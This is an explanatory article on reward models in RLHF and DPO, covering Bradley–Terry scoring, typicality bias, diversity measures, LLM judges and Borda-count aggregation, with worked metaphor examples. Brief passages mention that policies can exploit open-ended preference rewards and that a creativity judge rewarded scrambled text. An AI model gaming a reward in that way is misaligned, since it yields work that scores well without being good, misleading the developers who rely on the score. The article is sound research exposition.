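# How reward models trained on consensus quality affect the creativity and diversity of chatbot answers

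## From human comparisons to a fine-tuned chatbot

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and a chatbot is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer requests. The first and longest stage of training uses a very large body of text and produces a model that can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers correct this by fine-tuning the model, and much of that fine-tuning has relied on human judgement. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The developer then trains the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

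RLHF made language models much easier to use. But critics say that a reward model built from pooled judgements may favour familiar, broadly acceptable answers, and that chatbots trained against it may become less inventive and more alike. In the best-known example, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, collected 50 answers from each, and found that the largest group of answers compared time to a river. They argue that current training pipelines tend to assume "a single, consensus notion of quality". Their prompt is a convenient example to follow through RLHF because it has no correct answer.

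### From example answers to a scorer

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gathers prompts with good answers written by people or other models, and trains the language model to reproduce those answers. For the time prompt, an example answer might be "Time is a river that carries swimmers and stones alike." Training raises the probability of each word in the example, given the words before it. The trained model still produces a probability distribution over answers, so giving it the same prompt twice will often produce two different sentences.

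In the next stage of the standard pipeline, as described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the developer draws two answers from the SFT model and shows both to a rater. Suppose answer A is "Time is a river that never runs backwards", answer B is "Time is a weaver, and we only ever see the back of the cloth", and the rater picks A. The dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, without a reason or a grade. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that such records are not ground truth, because raters judge under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and two reasonable people may disagree.

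To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

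The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. For each pair, it minimises −log P(preferred answer over rejected answer), which is large when the scores put the pair in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every metaphor about time changes none of the predicted choices, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it does not change the best policy either.

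The formula also assumes consensus quality, meaning that each answer has one quality level on which raters would agree apart from noise. Bradley–Terry treats disagreement as random, with odds that depend on the gap in quality between the two answers. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Consensus quality is a decent approximation to the extent that those researchers are right, but not if the disagreement mostly reflects lasting differences in taste. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that developers use Bradley–Terry because it yields a simple training loss, not because it captures every source of variation in preference.

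### Optimising against the score

The language model now goes back into training, with the scorer in place of the rater. At this stage the literature calls it the policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives to answer y when the prompt is x. A frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model π₀, remains alongside for comparison. Training searches for the policy that maximises

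average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average runs over prompts and the answers that the policy produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models match, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto answers that were rare under the reference model. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which is a weak penalty.

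Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, since raters compared only answers from the SFT model, and it should stop the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer. Slocum and colleagues split the KL term into two matching parts. The cross-entropy part penalizes answers that are improbable under the reference model, and the entropy part favors spreading probability over many answers. In the standard objective, β sets the strength of both, so a developer cannot adjust them separately.

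This maximisation has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The policy's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that rises with the score, then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives the river metaphor three times the probability of the weaver. If the two have equal scores, the policy keeps the ratio of three to one. If the weaver scores 0.4 higher and β is 0.4, its probability relative to the river's rises by a factor of exp(1), about 2.7, which makes the two almost equally likely. At β = 0.2 the factor is exp(2), about 7.4, and the weaver becomes roughly 2.5 times as likely as the river. (Both values of β are well above the usual range, to keep the numbers readable.) An answer that is rare under the reference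 model therefore stays rare if it scores the same as the others, and only a higher score can make up the difference.

Developers don't compute the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. They approximate it with reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes higher-scoring answers more probable. The formula describes the result of an ideal training run, and a real run may produce a different policy.

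Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same destination without a separate scorer. Their starting point is the exact solution, which they rearrange to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x), which is the same for both answers, cancels. The resulting formula for the rater's choice contains only the policy, the reference model and β. The developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, raising the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments where the current policy has the pair in the wrong order. This avoids training a separate reward model and, in the basic version, generating new text. DPO is exactly equivalent to training a reward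 model first only if the fit is ideal, and with limited data the two methods can produce different policies. DPO still assumes consensus quality because it uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the score now implicit in the policy.

### Unusual, contested and creative answers

Jiang and colleagues write about raters' "idiosyncratic" preferences. Readers can easily apply the word to the answers too, where it refers to three different properties.

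An unusual answer is one to which the reference model gives low probability. "Time is a stapler in a swimming pool" would qualify. It would also get poor marks from nearly everyone, so it is neither contested nor creative. (The exact wording of any long answer has a tiny probability, so the comparison makes sense only between answers of similar length, or between ideas and not strings of words.)

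An answer is contested when raters disagree about its quality. For example, some raters may like "Time is a thief" for being short and clear, while others mark it down as a cliché. Even if it is contested, it is not creative in the sense used here, because it is a stock phrase that a language model will readily produce, and a creative answer must be unusual. Identifying contested answers takes many ratings of the same text. Jiang and colleagues collected 18,750 ratings, 25 per answer, for 15 answers to each of 50 prompts, and used the spread of the ratings to find the contested answers.

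A creative answer is both unusual and good by the standard of the task. Suppose the reference model rarely produces anything like "Time is an editor who cuts pages from the book you are still writing", and almost every rater admires the line. It is then creative but not contested. Most unusual answers, however, are not creative.

The distinction matters because a different part of the process affects each property, so evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other two. The KL penalty discourages unusual answers, whether they are good or bad. Fitting one score to many raters affects contested answers, including common ones. The process would penalise creative answers as such only if the scorer underrated good answers because they were unfamiliar. This could happen if raters had a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text over unfamiliar text of equal quality.

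### Measuring variety

A single answer can't show variety, so researchers sample many answers to the same prompt and compare them. The most common method uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Averaging over all pairs of answers gives one similarity score per prompt.

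That figure is easy to misread because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of same-prompt answers that expressed different ideas and found a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold at which Jiang and colleagues had seen convergence. Answers to unrelated prompts scored about 0.11, so they are a poor baseline for judging same-prompt answers.

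Entropy can measure diversity without embeddings, but the answers must first be sorted into categories by idea. If p is the share of answers expressing each idea, the entropy is −Σ p log p, and its exponential is the effective number of ideas. Five equally common metaphors give 5, while ten answers of which eight say river, one weaver and one thief give about 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each of 750 answers, from 15 recent models, compared time to. River appeared in 80.5% of them, and the effective number of metaphors was 6.23. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 that committed to one, the effective number was 1.86, less than a third of the figure for all the answers.

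The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed in *The Vendi Score*, combines the two approaches. It starts from a table of the similarities between all n answers, divided by n. The eigenvalues of that table (numbers that summarise how many independent directions it contains) add up to one, so they can serve as the shares p, and the score is again the exponential of their entropy. It equals 1 if all the answers are identical and n if none resembles another. Any faults in the similarity measure also affect the score. For example, two metaphors with different ideas but an embedding similarity of 0.7 count as about 1.5 effective answers, not 2.

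Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on collections with a known order of diversity. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them and how far apart the categories were. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score, and individual measures behaved differently depending on the embedding model. Each collection contained 10,000 simulated points or Wikipedia sentences, so the ranking may not carry over to a few dozen chatbot answers. The results are still a reason for caution about findings that rest on average similarity alone.

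### Where preference scorers remain in use

By 2026, RLHF was only one part of fine-tuning. For mathematics and code, developers use verifiable rewards: a program checks the answer or runs the tests, so no rater is needed. For other tasks, they may write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to judge each answer. A generative reward model is also a language model, one that writes its verdict as text instead of producing only a number through an added layer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based scorers apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. A metaphor about time has no such outcome, but a rubric can cover it. The result then depends strongly on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes.

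Recent training recipes handle open-ended requests differently. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon pipeline that starts with SFT, moves on to checkable mathematics and code, and ends with RLHF. RLHF comes last because a preference reward on an open-ended objective is the easiest for a policy to exploit. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, a gain in judged quality that does not measure variety. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional scalar reward models with a rubric-guided generative one, using the policy itself as the judge. Olmo 3, an open model family whose stages Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trace in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, goes from SFT to DPO to verifiable rewards, so preference data shape it without a separate reward model.

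A generative judge can still depend on human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large creative-writing judge on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes, used its verdicts to train smaller judges, and used those to choose the preferred responses for DPO. The Reddit votes therefore still determine, indirectly, which responses count as better.

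It is hard to establish how far any of this describes the most widely used chatbots. Chang and colleagues complain that developers give few details of their fine-tuning recipes, even for models whose weights are public. Jiang and colleagues could not determine why models from different companies answer alike, because the training details are proprietary. For most commercial systems, outsiders have to infer how much influence a preference scorer had in training.

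## How the comparison data come to favour familiar answers

Raters who keep choosing the river over the weaver may simply think it is the better metaphor. They may also have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, regard this bias as a major cause of diversity collapse, a large fall in the variety of a model's answers. Earlier researchers attributed the collapse to inadequate reward models or the optimisation process. But if the bias is in the comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly will reproduce it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, list typicality bias among the mechanisms that persist even as preference datasets grow.

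### The bias and its estimated size

Zhang and colleagues start their argument from psychology. Under the mere-exposure effect, people like things more after encountering them often. Research on processing fluency finds that people judge content that is easy to process to be truer and of higher quality. They also cite schema congruity theory, which predicts that people accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. These findings make a typicality bias plausible, but they concern human judgement in general, so the size of any bias among chatbot raters has to be measured using preference data.

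Zhang and colleagues write the learned reward as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here q is the true quality of the answer, α is the weight of the typicality bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in any comparison. The logarithm of a probability is negative and falls as the answer becomes rarer, so a positive α lowers the reward of every answer, and lowers it more for rarer ones. Suppose two metaphors are equally good, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and α is 0.4. The more common metaphor's reward is then higher by 0.4 × log(2.5), or about 0.37, and under the Bradley–Terry model raters pick it 59% of the time.

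To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed ratings that separate quality from overall appeal. They used *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of about 37,000 answers, four per prompt, all written by one 43-billion-parameter model. About 200 raters in the United States scored each answer separately, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team took correctness as the measure of true quality and helpfulness as the reward. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the answer with the higher helpfulness score was also the more probable one. They measured probability with two base models, which have had no fine-tuning, by averaging the log-probability over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer.

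The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would be judged more helpful about 59% of the time. When the team used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

The team looked at four more datasets: TL;DR (human comparisons of summaries), UltraFeedback (labels from GPT-4), HelpSteer2 (human ratings) and Skywork Preference (a mixture). Most of these lack separate correctness scores, so the team counted how often a base model assigned the preferred answer a higher likelihood. Across five base models and 2,500 pairs per dataset, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance.

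### How a small bias sharpens the distribution

The exact solution for the policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). If r contains α log π₀, that factor contains exp(α log π₀ / β), which equals π₀ raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π₀ already in the formula gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

When answers have equal true quality, the quality factor is the same for all of them, so their shares are proportional to their reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. Without typicality bias (α = 0), the power is 1. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which increases the most common answer's lead.

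Suppose the reference model compares time to a river with probability 0.5, to a thief with probability 0.3 and to a weaver with probability 0.2, and raters consider all three metaphors equally good by the standard of the task. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, each probability is raised to the power of 5, which gives 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032. Dividing each result by their sum gives new probabilities of about 92%, 7% and 1%. The effective number of ideas drops from 2.8 to 1.4, even though the metaphors are equally good.

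In this example, the weaver would draw level with the river if its true quality were 0.46 higher, a gap at which unbiased raters would choose it about 61% of the time. Without the typicality bias, a gap of 0.09 would be enough, and unbiased raters would choose it only 52% of the time. The bias therefore acts mainly as a tiebreaker, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, and a creative answer has to be clearly better than the common one to overcome it.

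The measured α cannot go directly into this formula, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. If a rater's bias follows the average, and all the answers have N tokens, the power becomes 1 + α/(βN). For metaphors of ten tokens, with the same α and β as before, it is 1.4, and the river's share rises only from 50% to 57%. For answers of a hundred tokens it is 1.04, so the shares barely change. Lowering β to 0.01, the bottom of the usual range, brings the power for ten-token metaphors back to 5. The estimates support the direction of the effect but do not establish that it is large, particularly for longer texts such as stories.

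### What else the estimate could reflect

A positive α shows that raters tend to prefer the more probable of two equally correct answers. This shows a bias only if correctness captures everything that makes an answer good. In HelpSteer, correctness means including all pertinent facts without errors, and two equally correct answers can differ in how clearly they present those facts. Wang and colleagues found that coherence, which covers clarity and consistency, correlated with helpfulness at 0.63. When they evaluated their own models, they measured coherence by low perplexity, which means high average probability per token. They therefore treated high probability as a sign of quality, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as typicality.

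There is a theoretical reason to expect this overlap. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) argues that an answer's reward should rise with its probability under the language model whenever the reward tracks quality and the model is well calibrated. α could therefore be positive even if raters had no preference for familiar answers. HelpSteer already contains ratings of coherence and verbosity, so an obvious next test would be to add them to the regression.

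Length could also account for part of the estimate. Verbosity correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer (0.26), and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a modest tendency for people to choose the longer answer. Length also affects the average log-probability, because the first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict and a short text has few later tokens to offset them. When Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) scored stories without the prompt in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the one-word story "Silence" came out as extremely surprising. They reduced this problem by placing the prompt before each story, and they also controlled for length. Zhang and colleagues' equation conditions on the prompt, but their regression has no term for length.

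The four additional datasets are not conclusive evidence of typicality bias, because the team did not match those pairs for quality. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in its dataset, but only 0.08 between length and helpfulness. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the above-chance rates there, but base models may have given correct answers a higher probability. The version of *Verbalized Sampling* submitted to ICLR 2026 presents the same percentages as agreement between base models and human preferences, a description that fits the data at least as well as typicality bias does.

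Quality also doesn't keep rising with probability. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared human quality ratings with model likelihood and found a "likelihood trap", in which ratings generally rose with likelihood but fell among the most likely sentences. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) similarly finds that good text tends to have a level of surprise close to the average expected under the model, not the lowest possible. A single positive α cannot describe both the rise and the fall. HelpSteer probably covers only part of this range, because its answers were sampled at each step from only the most likely tokens, those in the top 80% of probability.

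Whether the estimate applies to creative prompts is even less certain. The published α pools all the HelpSteer prompts, and generation and brainstorming each made up only about a tenth of them. Many of the others asked for summaries, classifications or facts from a supplied text. Familiar wording may well make an answer to a factual question more useful. Correctness scarcely distinguishes good metaphors from bad ones, so matching pairs for correctness leaves most of the difference in their quality uncontrolled. Wang and colleagues also analysed Open Assistant, an earlier dataset whose volunteers rated creativity, and found a correlation of 0.34 between creativity and overall quality. Those raters did not generally mark answers down for being creative, though a language model would not necessarily assign a low probability to the answers they called creative.

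### Answers that raters never see

Even raters with no typicality bias can choose only between the answers they are shown. If the SFT model compares time to a river in nearly every sample, most pairs will contain two river metaphors, and the raters' choices will show which one is better written. A rater who would have loved a comparison to a weaver can't express that preference in those pairs.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), a separate team at Meta, studied this problem for values instead of metaphors in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot prompts and, for each one, chose among an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B and three answers that the researchers had selected by hand. Two of these three were at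 opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular-rational against traditional values, and self-expression against survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security.

Participants differed widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of the human preference scores. Drawing more answers from one model did little to widen the range of values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, did not reliably widen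 the range either.

The team's remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to join it. They implemented it with a prompt that asks one model for four responses representing diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%. (Similar prompts can add variety when users ask for answers, but here the purpose is to improve the training data.)

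To test whether better candidates change what a model learns, Zhang, Milli and colleagues built three datasets from the prompts of PRISM, an existing preference dataset. The candidate answers came from ordinary sampling of one model, ordinary sampling of 21 models, or negatively correlated sampling of one model. A GPT-4o judge picked the answer closer to a chosen value, so the labels followed the same rule throughout. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat their original versions in value comparisons only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 models. With negatively correlated sampling, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment does not show that people would notice an equal improvement. It does isolate the effect of the candidates, and the sampling method mattered more than the number of models.

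The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer.

The study measured values, so its figures do not apply to creative writing, but the same constraint does. Comparisons between answers about rivers contain no direct evidence for scoring one about a weaver. The reward model will not necessarily give the weaver answer a low score, but the score depends on how the model generalises, and training before the comparisons partly shapes this. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models to the log-probabilities of the language models they were built from, and finds that such differences persist when the preference data are the same. If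 the candidate answers are narrow in range, these inherited tendencies may therefore have more influence on how the reward model scores unusual answers.

### What the instructions reward

Raters look for the kinds of quality their instructions describe. HelpSteer's guidelines defined five attributes, none of which was originality, so a rater who followed them had little reason to give extra credit for a surprising metaphor. Instructions can also ask for originality. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a collection for which 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a shared rubric and then scored texts on creativity, style and emotional resonance. The project kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on which was better. This rule makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the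 pairs on which tastes differ most.

Instructions can also address typicality directly. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), a study of image scoring, six annotators were told not to prefer a picture for being common or prototypical unless the prompt called for it. Most pairs of annotators reached moderate to substantial agreement, so people can apply such a rule fairly consistently. This agreement doesn't show whether the rule would reduce typicality bias in text. Testing that would require raters to judge the same answers with and without the instruction.

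### Machine raters and likely text

Developers increasingly replace human raters with LM judges, which are cheaper but can add their own preference for probable text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity, whether or not the judge had written them. People may share this tendency, but apparently to a lesser degree. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared ratings of news summaries and found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more strongly than expert annotators did.

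Later work disputes how much of judges' self-preference familiarity explains. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges gave answers from their own model family about twice the probability per token that they gave to other families' answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but the paper warns that quality could explain both the higher probability and the better rating. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own output among answers of similarly low perplexity, clearly on a coding benchmark but only slightly on a medical one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing only the stated author of a text changed its scores. Familiarity cannot explain that change because the text was identical. These results weaken the case that familiarity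 causes self-preference, but they don't establish whether judges also favour text they find probable when others wrote it.

Using several LLM judges does not necessarily add a wider range of preferences. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three judges agreed with one another about 80% of the time but with people only about 70% of the time. The judges evidently share some preferences that people do not, though these figures do not show whether typicality bias is one of them.

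The most direct evidence for creative writing comes from Nik Khah and Bahreini, who followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through fine-tuning and had every version judge which story was better in 200 pairs of short stories. They controlled for length, and each model judged only stories written by the other family. The OLMo-2 judges slightly preferred the more predictable story, by two or three percentage points on an average pair, and the base model already had most of this preference before fine-tuning. The Zephyr judges showed no such preference, and the version trained with DPO tended, if anything, towards the less predictable story. Because the study used only ten writing prompts, the researchers could not rule out a shift of about five points towards predictable writing on the most unequal pairs.

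That is much weaker than the typicality bias expected from the HelpSteer estimates, although small models judging stories are quite different from people rating mostly factual answers. A more serious problem appeared when Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the judges which story was more creative. Every fine-tuned judge failed a basic check that both base models had passed, and one chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. A developer who used such a judge to collect preferences for creativity could reward text that is unusual only because it makes no sense.

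## How a single score hides disagreement between raters

Raters with no typicality bias would still have different tastes. When a developer pools their comparisons, the reward model receives the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the rater's identity. Suppose raters choose the river over the weaver two thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits that share with a score gap of ln 2, about 0.69. The share could arise because every rater finds the choice difficult and picks the river two times out of three, or because two thirds of them always prefer the river and the rest always prefer the weaver. The score gap is the same in both cases, but raters have lasting differences in taste only in the second.

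More comparisons of the same kind do not separate the two cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed population cannot reveal the different types of rater, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more answers. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that two comparisons per rater can be enough under mild conditions. Both methods require the developer to know which choices came from the same person, and standard reward-model training does not use that information.

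### Ranking by Borda count

With only two answers, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher score. With more answers, each score summarises many comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the answers in the set.

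The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The proof rests on a property of the best fit. At the minimum of the training loss, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference to the loss, and for answer A this requires

average of σ(r(A) − r(C)) = average of P(A preferred to C)

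Both averages run over every answer C in the set, with A counted as drawing against itself. σ(t) is 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of t. The left side is the win rate the scores predict for A, and the right side is A's actual win rate, its Borda count. Training therefore matches each answer's overall win rate, even if it mispredicts individual comparisons. Since the left side rises with r(A), an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. DPO minimises the same loss, so its implicit scores follow the same ranking under the same ideal conditions.

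Real training departs from these conditions. Candidate answers usually come from a language model, which produces some far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues state a version of the theorem for this case, in which the Borda count is the win rate against a typical candidate. A real reward model also computes all its scores from one set of parameters, so it can't adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under this restriction, a linear reward model can give the lower of two scores to the answer every rater prefers. Borda count is therefore the result of pooling in the ideal case, and an actual reward model may do worse.

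Borda count also differs from average satisfaction because it discards how strongly people feel. It averages the share of other answers that an answer beats for each rater, rather than the value each rater places on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while the few who need it would benefit greatly. Mentioning the grant could give the higher average benefit and still lose most of the comparisons. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from comparisons alone.

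The same team tested the theorem in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so these contested options had the highest average value. The fitted scores closely followed Borda count, which ranks every contested option below an option worth only 0.5 to everyone.

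### Four answers and three groups

Suppose three equally large groups of raters compare four metaphors about time, a safe one called S and three others called X, Y and Z. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Group 1: X, S, Y, Z
- Group 2: Y, S, Z, X
- Group 3: Z, S, X, Y

S is nobody's favourite, but groups 2 and 3 both prefer it to X, and two thirds of raters also prefer it to Y and to Z. Its average win rate against the other three is therefore 2/3. X wins a third of the votes against S, a third against Z and two thirds against Y, for an average of 4/9. Y and Z also average 4/9.

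The scores follow from matching these win rates. X, Y and Z have equal win rates, so they must have equal scores. If S leads them by d, its predicted win rate against each is σ(d). This must equal 2/3, so d is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model predicts all of S's win rates correctly, but it predicts an even split between X and Y, when two thirds of raters prefer X. No set of scores can represent the majority preferences among X, Y and Z, because they form a cycle (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X).

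The comparisons don't measure how satisfied the raters would be with S. Suppose each rater would give 10 points to their first choice, 8 to their second, 3 to their third and 2 to their last. S then averages 8 points, while X, Y and Z average 5, because each comes first in one group, third in another and last in the remaining one. If a second choice is worth only 4 points, S averages 4 and the others still average 5. S keeps its lead of 0.69 because the comparisons have not changed, even though it now gives the least satisfaction on average.

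Halpern and colleagues say Borda count rewards broad acceptability more than strong support, and mention a long-standing criticism that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the next stage of training can amplify even a small reward gap into a strong preference for the majority view.

However, S does not have to be a familiar answer in this example. It would get the same score even if the reference model almost never produced it. Contested answers are at a disadvantage whether or not they are unusual.

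### When the contested answer wins

Pooling does not always favour the safe answer. If raters compare only X and S, and 55% prefer X, then X gets the higher score, however much the other 45% dislike it.

In the four-answer example, the result depends on the sizes of the groups. If group 1 grows while the other two stay equal in size, X overtakes S once group 1 contains more than 60% of the raters. At 70%, X leads by about 0.3, although group 2 still ranks it last and group 3 ranks it third.

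At 55%, X is the first choice of most raters and beats each of the other answers head-to-head. S still scores about 0.14 higher. It loses narrowly to X but beats Y and Z by large margins, so its average win rate is 66.7%, against 62.5% for X. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which does not always select an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

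The choice of candidates can also reverse the result. Suppose group 1 stays at 55% and the candidates now include three reworded copies of S that raters like exactly as much as the original. Each version of S then faces its near-copies in three of its six contests and wins only half of the votes in them. Its average win rate falls to 58.3%, and X, which beats every version of S, overtakes it with 58.8%. Adding copies of Z would have the opposite effect, since S beats Z by more than X does. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, along with a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The problem is likely to arise with chatbots because a language model can word the same idea in many ways. The scores then depend on how often each idea appears among the candidates as well as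 on what raters think of it.

### How disagreement disappears from the data

The calculations so far used every group's votes. In practice, developers often remove much of the disagreement before training starts.

Asking only one person about each pair hides disagreement, because the label looks the same whether everyone would have agreed with it or only just over half. The split can still show up across many similar pairs. If a third of raters prefer weavers to rivers, weavers will win about a third of those comparisons. But the developer cannot tell which pairs are contested, and the reward model has to infer this from the text.

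When several people do rate each pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems do this, and it changes the voting rule from Borda count to the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each answer wins. In the original example with equal groups, S wins all three of its contests and each of the other answers wins one. Because the labels now show S winning every time, a larger score gap always fits them better, so the gap grows until a penalty on large scores or the end of training stops it. The reward model can no longer distinguish a two-thirds preference from a unanimous one, because both produce the same label.

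Majority labels can also favour a contested answer over the safe one. When group 1 makes up 55% of raters, the contested answer X wins the majority in every comparison, so majority labels rank it first, whereas the full set of votes ranks the safe answer S first. The majority labels don't show that 45% of raters prefer S to X.

With very few raters, even the majority can be arbitrary. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a collection with two raters per item in each pool and found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Where they disagreed, an expert "majority" would depend on how the researchers broke ties.

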